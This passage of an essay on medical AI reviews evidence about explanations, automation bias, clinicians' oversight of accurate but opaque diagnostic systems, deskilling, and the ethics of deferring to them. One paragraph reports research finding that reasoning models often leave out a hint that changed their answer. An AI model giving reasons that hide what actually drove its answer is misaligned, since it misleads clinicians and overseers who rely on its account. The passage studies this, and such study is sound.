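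Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are too unreliable to support decisions about individual patients. Rudin would replace black-box models, but Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing them thoroughly, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

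According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi still wants people to use explanations to audit models for flaws and biases. An unreliable method can be good enough for that. Suppose engineers collect heat maps for 500 false alarms and find that 60 highlight a metal marker in the corner of the film. Even if some of the maps are wrong, the pattern is hard to miss, and the engineers can check it by covering the marker and running the software again. But a radiologist with one patient has only one map, and she can't tell whether it is wrong.

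Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that post-hoc explanations can help even if they don't reproduce the system's exact reasoning. In their view, these explanations can give clinicians a better sense of how a system behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy.

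### What happens when people see the reasons

The fairest test of an explanation is whether it helps a clinician notice bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw predictions from an AI model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

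Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. With the biased model, heat maps therefore reduced the loss by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). This is less surprising given that a heat map can mark part of a lung on an X-ray but can't show that the model is reacting to the patient's age.

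Those heat maps were made after the fact, whereas the marks in the retinopathy study came from the network's own calculation. Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the paper, judged sets of 60 photographs, chosen so that the network was right about exactly three-quarters of them. The doctors were right 61.1% of the time on their own and 75.8% when they saw the network's answer and its confidence. When they also saw boxes around the most suspicious squares, they were right 78.6% of the time, which was not a significant improvement.

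The boxes did make the doctors faster. They took 11.7 seconds per photograph with the boxes and 15.9 seconds with the answer alone, probably because the early signs of retinopathy are tiny and the boxes showed them where to look. For photographs where the network was wrong, the study found that the boxes had no effect on accuracy, but there were only 15 such photographs per set, too few to rule out a moderate effect. None of the doctors worked with after-the-fact marks, so the study can't show whether faithful marks lead to better decisions. It does show that faithful marks are better at finding disease. Of the network's own boxes, 94% contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for a common after-the-fact method.

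Written reasons at first appear to work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone.

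The figures from Spitzer and colleagues give little support to their view that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists see when GPT-4 was wrong. When the advice was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasons, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time if it came as a short answer. The reasons made them no better at rejecting bad advice, though they were at least as willing to accept good advice. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time even when the reasons contained errors, so they may not have been checking the reasons very closely.

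Part of the gain may also have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave short answers. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's answers and reasons were equally correct or incorrect in every format. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice differed most.

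When GPT-4 was wrong, the list of five diagnoses misled radiologists more than any other format. In those cases, they chose the list's top diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, even though the format resembles the way doctors reason and should encourage them to consider alternatives. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking about what might be missing.

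### The white-box paradox

Cabitza's group calls it the "white-box paradox" when adding explanations to AI advice has no effect or makes decisions worse. People ask for explanations partly to catch errors, but a plausible explanation can make an error more convincing. Clinicians may also follow wrong advice given without reasons, so an explanation is worth having only if it improves on the advice alone.

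The skin study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, shows the paradox in people without medical training. Xu and colleagues asked 623 of them to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. An AI system was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw one kind of explanation. The table gives the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

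| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right, and written reasons had the largest effect. They helped even when dermatologists had judged the text low quality, which suggests people were responding to how it sounded.

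Even so, people who saw written reasons had the highest accuracy overall. The average change depends on how often the AI is right:

average change = (share right × gain) − (share wrong × loss)

With ten of the AI's 12 answers right, written reasons give an improvement of 7.7 points and the answer alone gives 4.7. If the gains and losses stayed the same for other systems, written reasons would help more than the answer alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, written reasons would add 11.7 points and the answer alone would add 7.4.

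Oracular systems are very accurate by definition, so adding persuasive text to one would probably improve the average result. A study that measured only the average would report that explanations work. But the improvement would come from people deferring more, and the patients for whom the system is wrong would be worse off. Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, notes that explanations increase dermatologists' confidence and trust in AI. That increase would be desirable only if trust fell when the AI was wrong.

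Physicians seemed to do better than the public in the skin study. The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in each photograph themselves. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu's interpretation that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people it may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

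That may be true, but the study could hardly have detected much harm, because these physicians named the right disease only 11.5% of the time without AI, and someone who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by adopting the AI's wrong answer. A comparison with medical students is somewhat better evidence. On the same task, a larger share of students than physicians were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians, that share rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the AI's answer and written reasons before forming their own opinion.

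Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that physicians did best with the prediction alone. On average, they did about eight points better than with written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Physicians who saw written reasons were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, even when the AI's advice was bad, a benefit the other formats lacked. This is useful because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

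### Whether a fluent language model is still an oracle

A system that gives accurate advice followed by a page of reasons no longer looks oracular, but it still is unless those reasons are faithful.

The system in the skin study fails this test. GPT-4V explained a diagnosis that another model had made, and it would have explained a different one too. In one case, the image network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't there. More often, it applied real criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present. If a hospital adds a language model to a sufficiently accurate mammogram reader in this way, the system is still oracular, but the explanations will make it harder to recognise as such.

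When a language model makes the diagnosis itself, it is less clear whether its stated reasons are faithful to how it reached the answer. The model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer. MGH CLAI's *The AI Black Box* (2025) distinguishes problems that a model can solve only by working through written steps from simpler ones, such as recognising an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, where it may write out steps only because it was trained to. On this view, the reasons given for a difficult diagnosis based on a long medical history are more likely to be faithful than those given for a judgement about one image.

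A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can still leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently caused the change, so a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions weren't about patients. But a model giving medical advice might similarly be influenced by a referral letter that says "probable pneumonia" and cite only the X-ray in its reasons.

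It is sensible to treat a language model's written reasons as "little explanation" until someone has tested them on the kind of case in question. In principle, the test is simple. Researchers can change one detail of a case, such as the remark in the referral letter, and check whether the diagnosis changes and whether the reasons mention that detail. A model that regularly passed would no longer be oracular for those cases. A smooth style, or agreement with what a specialist would have written, is not evidence that a model would pass.

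Unfaithful reasons can still be useful if the clinician can check them, which is part of what Hatherley and colleagues have in mind. Suppose the radiologist with the score of 92 also gets the explanation that the calcium specks are fine and branching, a pattern typical of cancer. She can look at the specks again. If they do branch, she has a good reason to recall the woman, whatever produced the score. If they are round and scattered, she knows the explanation is wrong but not whether the score is wrong too.

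## Why clinicians struggle to catch the errors of an unexplained adviser

A radiologist who gets a score of 92 with no reasons has little to compare it with except her own reading of the mammogram. Hospitals still count on her to stop the software's mistakes. This is case-level oversight, in which a clinician checks each piece of advice before acting on it. A simple argument suggests that she will often fail at it, however skilled she is:

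1. To stop wrong advice, she has to be able to tell it from right advice.
2. Without reasons, all she can do is check whether the advice matches her own judgement.
3. The system is right more often than she is.
4. So when they disagree, the system is usually right, and overruling it usually makes the decision worse.

### When the clinician and the system disagree

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The clinician is right 85% of the time and the system 95% of the time. Suppose too that their errors are independent, which means that the system is no more likely to be wrong about the cases she gets wrong than about any others. In 10,000 cases, the results look like this:

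| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 8,075 | 425 | 8,500 |
| Clinician wrong | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

They disagree in 1,850 cases, or 18.5%. The system is right in 1,425 of these, or 77%. With *c* for the clinician's accuracy and *s* for the system's, the formula is:

share of disagreements in which the system is right = s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + c(1 − s)]

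If the clinician always went with her own judgement, she would be right in 8,500 cases. If she tossed a coin whenever she and the system disagreed, she would be right in about 9,000, and if she always followed the system, in 9,500. If she could tell which of them was right in every disagreement, she would be right in 9,925. Good oversight could therefore remove most of the system's errors, but she can't tell from a disagreement whether it is one of the 425 in which she is right or one of the 1,425 in which the system is right.

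She can also overrule the system only some of the time. Let *h* be the share of the system's wrong answers that she corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils:

final accuracy = s − s × f + (1 − s) × h

If a system is right 95% of the time, a clinician who corrects half of its wrong answers raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Changing about 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones cancels that gain. To improve on the system, the clinician must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If the system were right only 70% of the time, the ratio would need to be only about 2.3. Oracular systems are especially hard to oversee because the more accurate a system is, the better a clinician has to be at choosing when to overrule it.

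Suppose an AI adviser is right 95% of the time but doesn't explain its answers. A clinician has to treat every answer as having the same 95% chance of being right, unless she has other information about the case. An explanation that accurately reflected how the AI reached an answer could help her decide whether to follow it.

### Testing the assumptions

Clinicians often have information besides the software's advice. *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, a 2017 article by Cabitza and two colleagues, warns that software can use only what someone has recorded as data. A radiologist may know about an operation that left a scar, or have earlier mammograms to compare. Readers in Aberdeen often relied on earlier mammograms to dismiss flags from the AI system Mia.

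Facts like these can make a clinician much more reliable on a particular case than she is on average. Suppose she is right 99% of the time about cases of a certain kind, and the system is still right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in only 5.9% of these cases, and the system is right in only 16% of those disagreements, so she should overrule it. The same conclusion holds whenever she is more accurate than the system on such cases.

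So the argument doesn't show that clinicians should always defer. If our clinician were 99% reliable on half of her cases and 71% reliable on the rest, she would still average 85%. By trusting herself on the first half and the system on the second, she would be right 97% of the time, more often than either she or the system would be alone.

To do this, she has to know which cases belong in which half, and feeling sure is an imperfect guide. The system may also be more accurate than she is on the cases she finds easy. If it were right on 99.9% of those cases and she were right on 99%, it would be right in 91% of their disagreements. She has good reason to overrule the system on an obvious case only if the case is obvious because of something the system can't take into account.

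Two studies of Google's mammogram reader, both published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026, help test the other assumptions. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the software on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. This makes sensitivity look low, because many of these cancers were hard or impossible to see on the first mammogram.

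| | Google's software | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women recalled | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

The software flagged 25% of the interval cancers. It was better than the reader at finding cancer but slightly worse at clearing healthy women, so "the system is usually better" is true only of missed cancers. It did better on both among women attending their first screen, who have no earlier mammograms to compare. It recalled 7.1% of these women, against 11.8% for the first reader, and flagged slightly more cancers.

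The software's errors and the readers' errors were far from independent. At the two London services that appear in both studies, the software alone flagged 61% of the cancers, and adding the first reader's recalls raised this to only 65%. A reader with the average sensitivity of 43.7% and independent errors would have raised it to 78%. This is probably because people and software both find the obvious tumours and miss those that hardly show.

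Shared errors strengthen the case for deferring to the system when it and the clinician disagree. If each kept the same accuracy as in the table but both were wrong in 300 cases instead of 75, they would disagree in 1,400 cases, and the system would be right in 86% of them. But agreement would be less reassuring, because about 3.5% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, compared with 0.9% if their errors were independent.

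The clinician may also be mistaken about how accurate the system is. When Kelly and colleagues tried the software at the two London services in 2023–24, without letting it affect anyone's care, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had chosen the thresholds using mammograms from about 2016, and the X-ray machines and the mix of women had since changed. They adjusted the thresholds after about two weeks. Until then, a reader who judged each flag by the software's earlier record would have trusted it too much.

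Most flags in screening are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, even if the software is more accurate overall. She struggles to identify the few flags that are correct. The table also counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as one error each, although most people would consider the missed cancer worse.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the clinician makes up her mind before she sees the system's answer. Suppose she sees it first and adopts it in half of the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed. The two would then agree more often, but 3.2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong instead of 0.9%, because she would sometimes be copying the system's mistakes. The American rule that radiologists must read the images before looking at the software's marks guards against this. In the Swedish MASAI trial, by contrast, the radiologist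 could see the score from the start.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* cites two experiments that found signs of it well before deep learning reached clinicians. In a 2013 study, 50 people read mammograms with computer-aided detection, and the more skilled readers' sensitivity fell by 14% on difficult images that the software had marked. In a 2003 study, 30 trainee doctors interpreted electrocardiograms, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when the printout included a wrong computer diagnosis.

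In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, which was presented as an AI system's but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column of the table averages the two results, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions.

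| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Anyone who had copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. To improve on the system, radiologists had to be more than about 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to reject a right one. The inexperienced radiologists were about equally likely to do either, while the very experienced were 2.6 times as likely to correct a wrong one, just above the threshold.

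Inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Deferring to the system is reasonable for someone who believes this, but the belief was mistaken, and the ten correct suggestions at the start had encouraged it.

These percentages don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes at work. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than real systems are, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment also compared mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with incorrect ones, so the figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without advice.

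Experience seems to protect people better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, misleading advice nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancer cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy held steady. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic, since someone who is more reliable on a case has a better standard for judging the advice.

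Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten NHS mammogram readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 examinations without help. Six weeks later they read the same examinations with Lunit's software. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second in these images when they used the software.

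But the readers did not always follow the software. On 14 healthy mammograms where it had raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram. Only two did so when the software also marked it, giving scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which always followed the unaided one. That would explain both the missed cancers and the better specificity, so automation bias may account for only part of the fall.

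The influence on attention is useful when the software is right. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported another eye-tracking study in which AI support helped radiologists find more cancers and focus more on suspicious areas. But such a tool may also draw attention away from other areas.

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, mentions both tendencies and notes that recent studies question the hope that people and AI will catch each other's errors. DHInsights describes an experiment in which 180 radiologists in the United States and Vietnam read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI prediction and sometimes with information about the patient. In earlier tests, the AI had outperformed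 two out of three radiologists. The experiment's outcome led DHInsights to ask whether AI is worth having if people won't trust it.

None of these results shows that clinicians miss errors because the advice comes without reasons. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be an ordinary response to advice from a source that seems competent.

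Teaching clinicians about AI does not remove the problem either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Those whose suggestions contained serious errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions contained none. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

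Researchers have to give the same advice with and without reasons to isolate the effect of leaving them out. Most experiments that have done this found that explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice, and some found that explanations made wrong advice more convincing.

### What missing reasons add

Lebovitz and colleagues have made the closest study of how unexplained advice affects radiologists' daily work. They observed three departments of the American hospital where breast radiologists had complained about the software's marks. One was breast imaging, and the other two used AI to look for lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tools' results often contradicted a radiologist's first impression with no explanation, which left radiologists less certain than before.

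Only the lung radiologists regularly used the results to improve their diagnoses. They developed ways of questioning a result by relating it to their own knowledge, which took a lot of time when they were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI or accepted its answer without much thought.

The lack of reasons clearly contributed to the uncertainty, which arose when a result conflicted with the radiologist's view and she couldn't find out why. But the lung radiologists weren't given reasons either, and they still used the advice. An unexplained answer can therefore prompt a useful second look if someone has time for one. The study covered one hospital, and none of the departments studied had an AI that gave explanations, so it can't show how much explanations would have changed.

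The second Google study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, was a larger test of how people handle unexplained disagreement. It used mammograms from 45,602 women at the two London services. The researchers replaced the second reader's decision with the software's, then asked 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate the cases that needed it. For comparison, the pairs also arbitrated cases using the decisions of the original two human readers.

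With the software, the share of women whose cases needed arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the service that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the one that arbitrated every recall. Even so, the researchers estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

The arbitrators first looked at the images, including any earlier mammograms. They then saw the first reader's notes or sketches and the boxes the software had drawn. The software gave no scores or reasons. When a human second reader had asked for the recall, the arbitrators usually also had that reader's notes or sketch.

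After arbitration, the two procedures gave nearly the same results. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The software had found many more of the cancers that only came to light after the screening round, but arbitration removed most of them again:

| Cancers diagnosed later (371 women) | Two human readers | One reader and the software |
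|---|---|---|
| Flagged before arbitration | 51 | 124 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. Thirteen of the cancers were found in the original screening round, 28 between rounds (interval cancers) and 52 at the next round. In Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) call for more trust among experts and better explanations.

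Besides those 93 cases, the arbitrators overruled the software on 2,307 women without cancer, so about 96% of the recalls they rejected were false alarms. Better explanations would have had to help them tell the cancers from the false alarms. If explanations had merely made them more willing to agree, and they had accepted one in ten of those recalls, they would have caught about nine more cancers and recalled about 230 more healthy women.

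Whether it could have done so depends partly on where the software had drawn its boxes. The researchers knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women:

| Where the software had drawn its boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

A good reason might have changed the decision for the 24 women whose only box was on the cancer. For the 36 women in the last row, the software gave the right answer about the woman but marked the wrong place. A faithful explanation would probably have made the arbitrators more confident in overruling it, because the explanation would have described something harmless. Even a recall might not have led to a diagnosis in some of these cases, since a cancer that appears three years later may be too small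 to find at the time of the recall.

The researchers suggest that the arbitrators may have been unable to see why the software recommended a recall, but they also give other possible causes. The software did not use earlier mammograms, which were available for 75% of the 93 women but only about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the software. In a later survey, 12 of 21 readers called the software unreliable because it flagged too many calcium specks, and 12 mentioned its handling of cases with earlier images. They had learned some of its weaknesses without any explanations. Knowing these weaknesses helps a reader decide when to be sceptical, but it can also lead her to dismiss the occasional calcium flag that turns out to be cancer.

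### Loss of skill

A clinician's own judgement is her main defence against mistakes in unexplained advice, so it matters whether using AI weakens that judgement. In 2017, Cabitza and his colleagues warned about deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine has taken over the task, though they then had little direct evidence of it from medicine.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced a polyp detector at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics used the detector on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the detector arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

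Before the detector arrived, clinicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy stayed almost the same.

The fall in detection may have causes other than AI. Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period, and the later patients were slightly younger. More of them were also men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised detection. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could have missed other differences. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at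 Queen Mary University of London, who advised caution about blaming AI alone. According to The Hospitalist, detection fell more at clinics that had started with higher rates. That could mean that the best endoscopists had the most skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The endoscopists may instead have become less watchful on days without the detector, which would be easier to reverse.

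A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a polyp detector, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

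| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, the detector helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted odds ratio for adenomas in Poland was 0.69, which lies outside that range, so the Norwegian trial is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, though it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which account for much of the detectors' benefit, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

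If deskilling does occur, it would strengthen the argument for deferring to the machine. Suppose the accuracy of the clinician in the first example fell from 85% to 80%. The system would then be right in 83% of their disagreements instead of 77%. If she relied on her own judgement, she would still catch nearly as many of its errors, 400 in 10,000 cases instead of 425. The greater harm would come when the system was unavailable, because she would then be wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases instead of 1,500.

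Budzyń and colleagues suggest that explainable AI might help to protect clinicians' skills. That seems doubtful for polyp detectors, which draw a box around each suspected polyp, because an endoscopist can already see what is inside the box. She risks losing the ability to find polyps that the detector doesn't mark.

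## Whether it is right to act on accurate advice that nobody can explain

Clinicians who can't tell when an AI system's unexplained advice is wrong still have to decide whether to follow it. If the system is right more often than they are, following its advice will usually produce more correct decisions. Whether that is reason enough to follow it has long been disputed. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question and found authors on both sides, with no trend over time in either direction. The papers repeatedly cited Alex John London, who puts accuracy first, and Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice).

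### Aspirin, lithium and accurate software

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, connects the demand for reasons with an ideal of expertise. On this ideal, an expert can justify a recommendation from her knowledge of what causes what in her field. London thinks medicine often falls short of it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

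1. It is right to use a treatment that nobody fully understands if good evidence shows that it works.
2. Good evidence can also show that an opaque model is more accurate than the alternatives.
3. Choosing a less accurate alternative exposes patients to avoidable errors.
4. So doctors should prefer the more accurate model, unless the alternative has benefits that make up for its errors.

London argues against a "blanket preference for simpler models", which he calls a "lethal prejudice". About 25,800 of the women the English breast screening programme screens in a year have breast cancer, including interval cancers, so each percentage point of sensitivity lost means missing cancer in about 260 more women. Anyone who prefers a system that is easier to understand but less accurate needs a benefit that justifies missing those cancers.

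Some patients may agree with London. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues against him but mentions a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in health care than in other areas.

### What a drug trial measures

The argument draws an analogy between treatments that work and models that are accurate, but effectiveness and accuracy are different things. In a trial of lithium, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison and then count relapses or deaths. The result reflects everything that happens between the prescription and the outcome, including some patients stopping their pills. A test of a model's accuracy compares its answers with labels, often on old records, without affecting anyone's treatment.

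An accurate answer helps a patient only if a clinician believes it, acts on it and has something useful to offer. Hatherley and his co-authors quote the philosopher Thomas Grote, who says that we can't infer better outcomes from better diagnostic accuracy. For example, arbitrators rejected most of the correct flags that Google's mammogram reader raised on cancers that came to light later, though those flags would have counted as successes in an accuracy test.

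This is a strong objection to treating accuracy as proof of benefit, but not an argument for explanations, because researchers can test an opaque system the way they test a drug. The MASAI trial tested AI-supported screening this way, so its results reflect how radiologists reacted to the software. If such a trial showed that a system improved patients' health, the system would have much the same support as lithium, even if nobody could explain its scores.

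Following an oracular system's advice would differ from prescribing a drug in another way, however good the trial. Nobody can explain how the system got from a particular patient to its conclusion. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium doesn't know exactly how it works, but she knows she chose it for this patient because he has bipolar disorder and people like him did better on it in trials. Bjerring and Busch point out in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that a doctor usually knows the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in a drug's trials, and can use such facts to answer a patient's questions.

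Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people in a model's training data. That helps if developers publish the information. A doctor treating a 35-year-old should be wary of a model trained only on women over 50. But a woman can match the training population in every published respect and still get a high score because of an old scar. The drug comparison therefore gives good support to following unexplained advice when a trial has tested doing so, and much weaker support when there is only an accuracy figure.

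### Reliability as a reason for belief

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends opaque systems with a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see, although few could explain how the retina works. Similarly, a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if she has evidence that the model is reliable. That evidence can come from outside the algorithm, for instance from its record at other hospitals.

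Durán and Jongsma compare a black-box model to an MRI scanner, which doctors use without understanding its inner workings. Blackman and Veerapen are also sympathetic to black boxes, but they think this comparison fails because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics.

A harder problem for reliabilism is that a process can be reliable for one group and unreliable for another. A mammogram reader may be right about most women but wrong about many with dense breasts. A woman with dense breasts belongs to both groups, and her doctor needs to know which group's accuracy rate to use. Evidence of reliability can also go out of date, as it did for Google's software in London, where its old thresholds produced too many flags. An explanation might reveal that a patient belongs to a group the model handles badly, but testing the model separately on each group might reveal this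 too.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reduces the dispute to two claims. According to the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if someone offers her an after-the-fact explanation that lets her understand it. According to the Validation View, she is justified if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. The two views conflict when a system has been validated but its output comes with no such explanation.

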